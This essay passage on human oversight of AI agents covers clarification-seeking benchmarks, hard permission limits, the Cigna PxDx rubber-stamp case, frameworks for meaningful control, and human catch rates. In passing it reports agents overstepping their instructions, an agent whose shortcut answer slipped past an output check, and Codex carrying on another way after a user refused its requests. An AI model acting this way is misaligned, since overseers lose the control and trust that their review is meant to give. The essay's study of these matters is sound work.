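Here μ is the value the robot expects from the action, and σ² measures its uncertainty about that value. E[π′] measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the true value, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot should wait if it is uncertain and the human is responsive, but not if it is nearly certain that the action is good and the human overrules it almost at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might hold, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics.

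Relying on this for oversight is a problem because the agent does the calculation. An agent that is too sure of itself, or underrates its reviewer, will decide to go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that overconfident agents will be hard to correct and underconfident ones ineffective. The argument about the toddler is sound, but an agent could wrongly apply it to a competent clerk. It seems safer for the company to set the main conditions for asking in software that the agent can't change. The agent can then make additional requests when it has doubts, but it should never skip a required one because it is confident.

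### Who supplies the probability?

A company can estimate p from its records if the agent has been running for a while. But it can't tell from an average of one wrong payment in 1,000 which of today's payments is suspicious. That requires judging each payment individually, and the agent is the obvious candidate to do this because it has already read the invoice.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was in each kind of case. They estimated the accuracy at which each model was equally likely to act and to hand over the decision. This threshold ranged from 53% to over 100%, which means some models would usually hand over a decision even if they were certain to be right. Differences in size or model family didn't explain the range. Without the accuracy information, the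 models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition.

Telling a model how much worse an error is than a handover can help if the model also reasons for longer. If an error is four times as bad as a handover, the model should act alone only when its accuracy is above 75%. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 64.7% of the time at first, and 87.1% when it was told how the two compared and reasoned for longer. Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model, improved from 62.0% to 78.8% with both changes but hardly at all with either one alone. Training on worked calculations brought Qwen to almost 100%, even on a type of decision it hadn't trained on. It fell to about 84% when it wasn't given information about its accuracy, because training had taught it to use that information correctly but not to estimate its accuracy itself.

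A common reason for a high p is that the instructions leave something out. An agent that doesn't notice the gap will guess with misplaced confidence. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) tested whether agents ask about such gaps, using 500 software problems. A language model removed details from the descriptions, and a second model played a user who knew the full version. When the instructions merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask in 44% of the cases with missing details and asked needlessly in 8% of the complete ones. When the instructions called questions critical to success, these rates fell to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, however strong the encouragement, while Llama 3.1 70B with the strongest encouragement also asked questions for 93% of the complete descriptions.

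When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask questions, success rates on the incomplete problems rose by up to 74% relative to working without answers. Claude Sonnet 4 looked through the code first and then asked about what it couldn't find there. It got nearly as much information from four questions per task as Qwen 3 Coder got from six. The simulated user was always available and never got tired, so a real person might have been less helpful by the sixth question.

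Having a separate agent look for missing information helps further. In *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026), one agent did this while another wrote the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this setup solved 69.4% of incomplete problems, against 61.2% for a single agent, and asked fewer questions on simple tasks. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that this approach still misses many necessary questions. Its own method generates a wide range of possible questions, then keeps those whose answers would change how the program behaves. With up to five questions allowed, it best balanced asking necessary questions against avoiding needless ones with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

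An agent can learn more by asking fewer, better questions. The method in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (2026) covered 7–39% more of what ambiguous tasks required than the methods it was compared with, while asking 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions. But an agent can't ask everything at the start, because some gaps appear only once the work is under way. Scale AI built its test *HiL Bench* around such gaps, and notes that an agent with fifty questions per task is slower than doing the job by hand. An agent also has to use the answers well. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Guess, Just Ask* that questions improved both the written requirements and the resulting code across 341 software projects, but the models that were best at asking didn't necessarily write the best requirements.

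These tests measure whether agents ask when something is unclear. Under the asking rule, agents should also ask more readily as the possible loss grows, but the evidence that they do is weaker. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 kinds of maintenance task in 2,208 wordings. Some wordings placed the action on a contained system, and others on a shared or live one, where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it. Agents acted in 65.5% of the low-stakes cases and 64.0% of the high-stakes ones. They asked more often when the target was unclear, such as which of several old branches to delete. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent a specific question to ask, whereas danger alone doesn't.

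In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which agents acted, depending on the setup, they affected the wrong thing or went further than necessary. Those rates come from deliberately vague instructions, simplified systems and fairly weak models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so they are a poor guide to how often the best agents of late 2026 would overstep. The agents' lack of response to stakes is more worrying, because it appeared in all five setups. The surrounding software also affected how often agents asked. The same OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex software but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, possibly because Codex gives the model a dedicated way to ask.

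One remedy is for the agent to judge how unclear a request is and for the company to decide when that requires a question. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent scores how unclear the request is from 0 to 1 and must ask if the score reaches a set threshold. A company could set a low threshold for changes to bank details and a high one for filing, so the agent wouldn't have to weigh the stakes.

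A separate monitor could also supply the estimate, but current ones are unreliable. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models as monitors on the records of 100 real coding sessions, each cut off just before the user objected to a decision the agent had made. The best model scored about 0.52 out of 1 at identifying that decision.

### When averages are a poor guide

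Even with good estimates, the expected loss per action doesn't show how the risk of ruin adds up over many actions. If each action has a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $1 million, an agent that takes 10,000 of them a month has about a 70% chance of causing the loss within a year. The expected loss is again $10 per action, so asking the reviewer who catches 13.6% saves an average of $1.36, less than the $2 cost. Even asking her every time would reduce the chance of the loss only to about 65%. A company that couldn't survive the loss needs to make it impossible, for example with a bank limit on total payments.

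The rule also depends on whose losses count. Suppose a payment has a 1% chance of being late, which would cost the company $20 in staff time and cost the supplier $3,000 because the supplier would miss its payroll. The company's own expected loss is 20 cents, so a $2 review looks wasteful. With the supplier's loss included, the expected loss is $30.20, and even the weak reviewer is worth asking. The off-switch game also leaves out other people's losses, because the robot serves only the person who holds the switch. Companies can count everyone's losses, but they have little reason to unless a contract or a law makes them. Even if they did, small conveniences for many people could outweigh a serious harm to one.

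Often nobody knows p. If an agent makes n payments without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.02%, the threshold for a $10,000 payment and a perfect $2 reviewer, the company would need about 15,000 payments in a row without an error. At 1,000 payments a month, that takes 15 months, and a new kind of fraud could suddenly make that record irrelevant. There is no agreement even on which actions are risky. Turan had a language model play three different reviewers and label the 125 actions. It labeled 87 of them safe as the pragmatic reviewer and 45 as the cautious one.

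A worst-case rule doesn't require an estimate of p. The company assumes that the action is wrong and considers what would follow. If the company couldn't bear the result, or the action would harm someone whom nobody could compensate, the agent shouldn't act alone, whatever the estimate of p. Almost any action has a disastrous worst case if one is imaginative enough, since even a polite email could start a lawsuit. The rule is therefore usable only if the company limits itself to what the agent's permissions allow, and then narrows those permissions until the worst result is bearable. Some people would go further and keep certain decisions with humans regardless of the numbers.

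Hard limits have to hold even when the agent's judgement fails. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose a written "behavioral envelope" that defines what an application's agents may do, with separate software to enforce it so that the limits don't depend on the agents' own compliance. Ji and colleagues suggest that the operating system should intercept the most destructive commands and either block them or require outside confirmation. Zhu and Cai would extend an agent's permissions beyond such limits only if whoever wants the extension provides evidence that the agent's authority is bounded, that people can detect its failures and that recovery is safe.

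A company can also set a ceiling on errors instead of putting a price on each one. In *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), a verifier scores an AI system's answers and releases those above a threshold, and a person takes over if no answer passes after a set number of attempts. The company automates as much as it can while keeping the error rate among released answers below its ceiling. If no setting achieves this, it can send everything to a person. A stricter threshold doesn't always lower the error rate, so the company has to measure it using answers that experts have checked. Under a ceiling, a €5 mistake counts the same as a ruinous one, so this approach suits large numbers of similar actions, such as filing invoices, better than a mix of actions with different stakes.

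Hard limits also produce false stops. A $5,000 cap on payments will block a genuine invoice for $6,000. If that happens once a week, a clerk can easily check the invoice and pay it herself. But if half of the invoices are above the cap, she is back to approving a long stream of mostly genuine payments, and she will probably catch a smaller share of the bad ones.

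## What makes oversight meaningful and not nominal?

In two months of 2022, doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, rejected more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported this in 2023 from internal company documents. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, software called PxDx checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of those that justified the test. If it wasn't, the claim went into a batch of rejections for a doctor to sign. Former employees said the doctors signed without opening patients' files.

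One Cigna doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. At the average pace, that is about 40 hours of work. At five minutes per claim, it would have taken about 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work. The same doctor rejected a claim for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. The patient appealed, and Cigna turned him down because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside doctor then read his file and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

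Cigna replied that the story was full of errors. It said it used PxDx for only about 50 low-cost procedures, always after treatment, and paid 94% of these claims automatically. It also said the software only matches codes, without using algorithms or AI, and that medical directors review the claims that don't match. When asked whether doctors could reject claims without examining them, Cigna called that description "incorrect" but gave no details. It didn't dispute the 1.2 seconds in this reply or in the four objections that ProPublica published in May 2023. The 94% figure covers claims paid without a doctor's review, so it doesn't show how carefully doctors reviewed the others.

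Patients sued Cigna, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected the company's reading of a promise that a medical director would decide. On that reading, an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, and nobody has yet proved them. Cigna (2025) denies that its decisions on the patients' claims broke federal benefits law. The two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) shows they were still questioning witnesses in August 2026.

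A better defence of PxDx is that medical judgement went into writing the list. A former paediatrician led the team that wrote it, and he told ProPublica that it let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. That would be oversight set in advance, and it may work well for ordinary cases. But the doctor's signature would then add only the impression that a doctor had considered the case.

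### What real oversight requires

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control" in 2018, which Baum and colleagues restate. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. A system tracks a reason only if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. PxDx tracks the diagnosis code, since Cigna pays the claim if the doctor's office resubmits it with a code on the list. It tracks nothing else in the patient's file. The second, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or operates the system understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it.

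Tracking depends on which reasons count and whose they are. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later separated reasons close to an action from more distant ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car can brake, merge and yield perfectly and still fail to follow its driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. PxDx may have tracked Cigna's wish to cut costs very well, but not the interests of the patient with the $350 bill.

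Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the person instead. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that someone can do this reliably only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores her objections.
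- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. Her knowledge doesn't have to be perfect.
- Self-control: she can decide on any available course of action and follow through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests their due.

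Sterz and colleagues consider the first three sufficient for moral responsibility, so they summarise effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much a given situation requires. By the former employees' account, Cigna's doctors lacked epistemic access. Their intentions are harder to judge, because Cigna says they had no incentive to deny claims but also sent them a monthly scorecard showing how fast they cleared PxDx cases.

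Rules meant to make reviewers more careful can backfire. Sterz and colleagues warn that a reviewer who must file a report whenever she overrules a system may approve doubtful cases to avoid justifying herself. Requiring a short reason for approvals too would at least remove the imbalance. The job itself also matters. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links the four conditions to research on work design and suggests that a satisfying job makes fitting intentions more likely, though it can't rule out bad ones.

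*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing whether coding agents could do ordinary scientific work acceptably. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the agent's answer fell within the permitted margin. The team would have passed the agent if they had checked only its answer.

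Another task was to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher could check the labels by plotting the left and right legs, which alternate when a fly walks. If the two lines on the plot don't alternate, something has gone wrong. But an agent may also move data between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. If it doesn't adjust the indices, every label shifts by one video frame and the plot still looks plausible. The check is useful because it takes seconds, but the researcher has to know which errors it can't reveal.

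Passi and Singh conclude that to oversee an agent, people must know what it can do and how it fails, observe its intermediate steps as well as its results, control what it may do, and intervene in time. Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is of little use to people who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh found that builders of the agents they observed had provided mostly ways to intervene, and suggest that this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

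A complete log is rarely such an account. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to name two cities. The laboratory team examined its agents' work mainly after each run ended, so the fieldwork is better evidence about reviewing finished work than about supervising an agent as it acts.

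*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents the consensus of 20 researchers after a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. They define oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks, and they judge it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. To monitor successfully, the overseer must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene successfully, she must be able and willing to act and have a workable action available.

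This breakdown helps identify why oversight failed. Suppose a clerk misses a fraudulent invoice. Perhaps the system never displayed the warning, or displayed it where nobody looks, or she saw it and took it for a glitch. Training would help with the last problem but not the first. Gaube and colleagues also give oversight roles to developers, who should look for patterns across many cases and change the system, and to compliance staff, who enforce legal and contractual duties. When they applied their template to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that each would rely on the other, leaving responsibility too diffuse.

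All four accounts require somebody to understand what is going on and be able to change it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kevin Baum and Markus Langer helped write the paper by Sterz and colleagues, the Dagstuhl paper, and the restatement of tracking and tracing. The accounts differ mostly in what they assess. Tracking concerns the system's behaviour, so a well-designed system could satisfy it with nobody watching. Sterz and colleagues assess the person overseeing the system, Passi and Singh look mainly at the overseer's tools and working conditions, and Gaube and colleagues assess the results.

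Judging oversight by results alone can be misleading. A clerk who approves every payment a day late may prevent some fraud, because a few suppliers will report during the delay that their email was hacked, but an automatic delay would prevent the same fraud. A reviewer can also meet all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions and still prevent little harm, if the agent's worst mistakes are in actions that nobody sends her. It makes sense to use the conditions to design a reviewer's job, and then measure the results to check the design.

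### Two approvals of the same change

Suppose the invoice agent receives an email saying that a supplier has changed banks, and the agent asks for approval to change the account number. The request goes to Maria at one company and to Jonas at another.

| | Maria | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The agent's summary: "Supplier has changed banks. Details match the email." | The email, both account numbers, and the supplier's phone number from the signed contract |
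| Time | A few seconds between other requests | Ten minutes |
| Authority | Can refuse, but has to justify it to her manager | Can refuse without asking anyone |
| Alternative to approving | The invoice becomes overdue | Payment waits a few days, as agreed with suppliers, while he confirms the change |

The summary Maria sees may be accurate and still worthless, because the new account number will match the email even if the email came from a fraudster. Jonas can call a number that the fraudster didn't supply, which gives him evidence independent of both the email and the agent. A longer or better-written summary wouldn't give Maria that evidence.

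Maria has causal power, because the change won't happen if she refuses. She may also be alert and well-meaning, but she lacks epistemic access or, in Passi and Singh's terms, knowledge and observation. In Gaube and colleagues' breakdown, her oversight fails at the first step because the information she needs isn't available to her, so telling her to concentrate harder wouldn't help. Even if she becomes suspicious, refusing means an overdue invoice and an awkward conversation with her manager. Sterz and colleagues would call refusal a real but unattractive option, and after a few such conversations she may stop refusing.

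If the email is genuine, Maria and Jonas will both approve the change, and both companies' records will show a name, a time and the word "approved". An auditor who reads only those records can't tell the two kinds of oversight apart.

### Would disagreement have changed the outcome?

A simple test of oversight is whether the outcome would have changed if the reviewer had disagreed. This test follows from Sterz and colleagues' point about pseudo-options. Oversight that looks like control can fail it because the agent carries on regardless of the answer, a manager overrules every refusal, or the agent rewords the request and resubmits it until somebody accepts it. A company can check for these failures by refusing a few harmless requests and watching what happens.

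But Maria passes this test, so it can't be enough. It shows that a refusal matters, but the company also needs to know whether she would have refused if the change had been fraudulent. This applies the idea of tracking to the reviewer instead of the machine. Jonas will refuse if the supplier tells him on the phone that it never changed banks, while Maria would click the same button whether or not the change was fraudulent.

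The catch rate is roughly the share of harmful actions the reviewer recognises multiplied by the share of her refusals that stand. If Jonas recognises 80% of fraudulent changes but his manager overrules half of his refusals, he stops 40%. If Maria recognises 5% and nobody overrules her, she stops 5%. More authority would not raise Maria's catch rate, but Jonas's company could double his, without training him, by letting all his refusals stand.

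A reviewer who never refuses anything may still be checking properly. Suppose one change in 200 is wrong and the company makes 240 changes a year. A perfect reviewer would then have nothing to refuse in about 30% of years. The company would learn more by submitting a few changes it knows to be wrong, with payments blocked, and counting how many the reviewer stops.

### Approval after the fact

A reviewer's answer also has to come while it can still change the outcome. If the agent has already sent €10,000 to a fraudster who has emptied the account, asking Maria to approve the payment only notifies her of it. Even if she were as well informed as Jonas and had full authority to refuse, the money would still be gone. Passi and Singh point out that small early mistakes compound as an agent works, so finding them at the end of a run leaves little or no room to intervene.

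A review can still be meaningful after the agent has acted, if the effect can be undone. For example, Jonas can properly review a new account number that the agent has already saved, as long as no payment has gone to it.

Some approval requests arrive before the agent acts but leave the reviewer too little time to intervene, so they are effectively notifications. Sterz and colleagues point out that extreme time pressure can remove an overseer's causal power altogether, for example when they have only a split second to override a system. A 30-second veto window has the same effect on a reviewer who needs ten minutes to reach the supplier.

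In the Cigna case, patients could get a rejection reversed on appeal. The patient with the blood test did, but only after two rounds of review and seven months after the test. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx rejection. A decision that people can reverse but seldom do should get nearly as much care beforehand as an irreversible one.

### Can a duty to oversee do harm?

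Ben Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world on government algorithms and argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. As Sterz and colleagues summarise his case, there is little evidence that people can reliably supervise such systems. People follow bad outputs and override good ones, and remedies such as training have had inconsistent effects. Yet requiring oversight reassures people that somebody is in control, so an agency can use a flawed algorithm that it might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. Green wants institutions to show that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

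Organisations often buy AI systems because they expect them to make better decisions than people, yet they then appoint the same people to correct the systems' decisions.

The strength of Green's argument depends on what would happen without the oversight requirement. Suppose a system makes 100 harmful errors a year and its reviewer catches ten. If the organisation would have used the system anyway, the reviewer prevents ten harms. If it could use the system only because it promised human review, the other 90 harms happen because of that promise. Green's argument is therefore strongest where oversight is a condition for using the system, as under a law that allows automated decisions only if a person reviews them.

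Defenders of oversight duties accept much of the criticism but draw a different conclusion. Sterz and colleagues read the evidence as mixed, because operators have caught machines' errors in documented cases and research is identifying what helps them. In one method, the system proposes a list that contains the right answer with at least a chosen probability. If the list has only one entry, the system decides alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the list. On some tasks, people who had to choose from the list made the combined decisions of person and system more accurate. Gaube and colleagues see oversight as one of several safeguards, for the risks that technical measures don't remove. They agree that it can become merely symbolic and want organisations to measure whether it works.

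These replies make a convincing case for better oversight, but they don't address Green's complaint about who has to provide the evidence. If an organisation may use a system first and improve the oversight later, the people affected suffer the harm from any mistakes made in the meantime. That may be acceptable for filing invoices, but it is much harder to justify for decisions about medical care.

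Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 objection is about blame. She used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs blame that would otherwise fall on the system and the organisations behind it. Passi and Singh apply the idea to agents, whose users may be better placed to take the blame than to prevent the harm. If the email to Maria's company was fraudulent and €15,000 goes to a stranger before the supplier complains, the record will show that Maria approved the change but not who designed her screen.

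Maria isn't morally responsible for the loss under Sterz and colleagues' definition, because she lacked the knowledge it requires. People in her position seem to feel the same way. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment on overseeing drones in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and a crash. Their view may be accurate, but it should worry a company that wants vigilant reviewers.

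One reply to Elish is to give people the means to exercise the responsibility they are assigned. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations name who can halt an agent, revoke its access or demand its records, and that they count the time this takes as part of the job. They also want builders to make agents' work easier to inspect, so that the user isn't the only safeguard. Baum and colleagues go further, arguing that whoever sets an agent's terms must answer to the people it harms, even if she did nothing wrong, because she had the chance to take precautions. On that view, the manager who gave Maria a summary and a button, rather than Maria, should explain to the supplier where its money went.

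## How often do people catch an agent's mistakes?

In three experiments from 2026, people stopped about 14% of dangerous commands in coding sessions, fixed 39% of hidden defects in an agent's code, and blocked 60% of the actions an assistant took beyond its instructions. The rates differ so much because the experiments differed in how visible the mistakes were, how often they came up, and how much people knew about the work. Even 60% is low, given that many companies treat human oversight as their last safeguard.

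### One dangerous command in a coding session

The lowest figure comes from a trial by Anthropic, which also supplied the catch rates in the earlier calculations. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving it did no damage.

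Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands. Testers refused the command about 17% of the time when it came early in a session and about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more requests.

With this many testers, chance could move the overall figure by only about two percentage points. The decline over the session is harder to interpret. Each tester saw a single dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to make the swap. Only testers who had already answered 50 requests could be in the late group, and they may have clicked fastest from the start.

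The testers also weren't working on their own projects. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read a command, and she knows which folders matter. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care than usual, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than a subtle one. The overall effect of these differences is unclear. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the trial to explain why it was making the automated checker the default, so it would be valuable for somebody else to repeat the trial.

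Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so some of the 143 may have refused for reasons unrelated to the danger. In everyday use, people refuse about 3% of requests. If the testers refused harmless commands at the same rate, they recognised some of the dangerous ones, but not many.

### What approval rates show

The 3% comes from Anthropic's usage data, in which Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of how well people catch mistakes, because even a perfect reviewer rarely refuses anything when few requests are harmful. It looks worrying only when combined with the trial's result, which suggests that most people would have approved the harmful request too.

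Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of those plans may have been safe but not what the user wanted, so the figure isn't a catch rate. It does show that people are willing to say no. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the work in ordinary language and the user can compare it with what she wanted. A command may be a line of symbols she has to decode, and it is one of dozens she is asked to approve that day.

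### Confident without the right evidence

People can also miss mistakes while working hard to find them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the compulsory checks fail, with a comment pointing to the problem, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect that passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

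In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal the mistake, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing with a cancelled charge wouldn't.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. The table shows how far they got.

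| Step | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 fixed without a targeted test |

Dissanayake and colleagues use these results to separate three things that people call oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully someone thinks she has checked. Behavioural oversight is what she visibly does, such as running tests, rereading the requirements or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether she finds and fixes the problem. If a fraudster emails a new account number, a clerk who compares the number with that email and feels sure it is right has perceived and behavioural oversight, but not effective oversight, because she has missed the fraud.

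Participants' confidence gave almost no warning that they had missed the defect. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Time was a better indicator. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they found the defect, they also spent more of their time not typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking. Software that measures activity by clicks and keystrokes could therefore wrongly classify the best reviewers as idle.

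Participants produced the evidence needed to expose the silent defect in about half of the tasks, according to the paper's figures, although the paper concludes that they never did. In 34 of the 43 misses, participants didn't produce this evidence. In five they misread it, and in four they saw the defect but failed to fix it. The 39% average depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, as the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

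### Where people do better

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found a much higher catch rate among people outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The user's requests required 11 of these, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went too far, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. Most of them approved one overreaching action that few travellers would mind, an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call, they blocked 68% of the overreaching actions.

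These participants spent only about eight seconds on each action, so they weren't unusually thorough. But Yan described every action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount, which made it easy to see that a lounge pass, for example, wasn't on the list. The day was also short, with only 18 actions. In a second group, an automated checker handled eight harmless actions and asked about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. That group blocked 53.9%, so fewer requests didn't make people better at judging them, at least over such a short day. A third group, who wrote their own rules in advance, blocked about 20 percentage points less than the first.

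Supervising an agent can protect people from manipulative website designs, such as hidden terms. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that in 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when they were supervising an agent. Some avoided a manipulation without identifying it. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the page, which narrowed what they noticed. Outside experiments, a human reviewer stopped an agent's harmful contribution in a 2026 incident involving the UK AI Security Institute.

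People caught a larger share of the mistakes in experiments where mistakes were more common. Yan's participants faced a bad action more than a third of the time, and a third of the tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* had a silent defect. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 requests. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that frequency is the reason. If it is, people supervising a good agent would be more likely to miss a seriously harmful action, because such actions are rare, as they were for Anthropic's testers.

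### How developers supervise agents at work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers supervised agents by setting limits beforehand, planning the work with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. They did little watching because most gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, so it was easier to review the result.

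Reviewing was hard for other reasons. The developers hadn't written the code, so they understood it less well, and there was a lot of it. If they asked the agent to fix one thing, it might change others, so they had to read everything again. One developer approved every line of serious software personally, because colleagues relied on that knowledge in meetings. Others used four shortcuts:

- They assumed that the agent had done what its plan described.
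- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the results for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

Dhanorkar and colleagues think developers need these shortcuts because there is too much material to review, which seems fair. But each shortcut has a predictable weakness. In *Looks Fine to Me*, passing tests gave false reassurance, and developers who trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects skip checks where they are least able to notice an error. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that they "looked legit".

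A year later, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found similar habits in a larger group. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, they interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another said they read nothing when a delivery was due in three hours.

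More encouragingly, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, as they should when the stakes are higher. But these answers measure how carefully people think they check, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the commands that should have prompted a closer look.

Refusing a request may not stop an agent from doing what the person wanted to prevent. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent with the refusals. A person who refuses an action may be ruling out only that command or anything that has the same effect, and current approval buttons rarely let them specify which.

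### Going along with the agent

An attentive reviewer can still miss an agent's mistakes after adopting its view of the problem. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite signs that it is wrong, and people show a similar deference when choosing between two answers that are both reasonable. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial of this deference. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to work with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end an advice programme for farms.

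The analysis involved four choices, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent made an honest case for it. The analysts, who didn't know about the coin flip, chose that option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The agent's randomly chosen preference about the final recommendation shifted the analysts' recommendations by only about 17 percentage points, which could be chance. But its preferences on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common one. Even when an expert reserves the final decision for herself, the agent may already have settled it through earlier choices that looked like technical details.

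When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. If a manager had asked whether they had exercised independent judgement, the analysts would probably have said yes.

Both options were reasonable here, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the trial doesn't show that experts would accept a bad argument as readily. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This flaw is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

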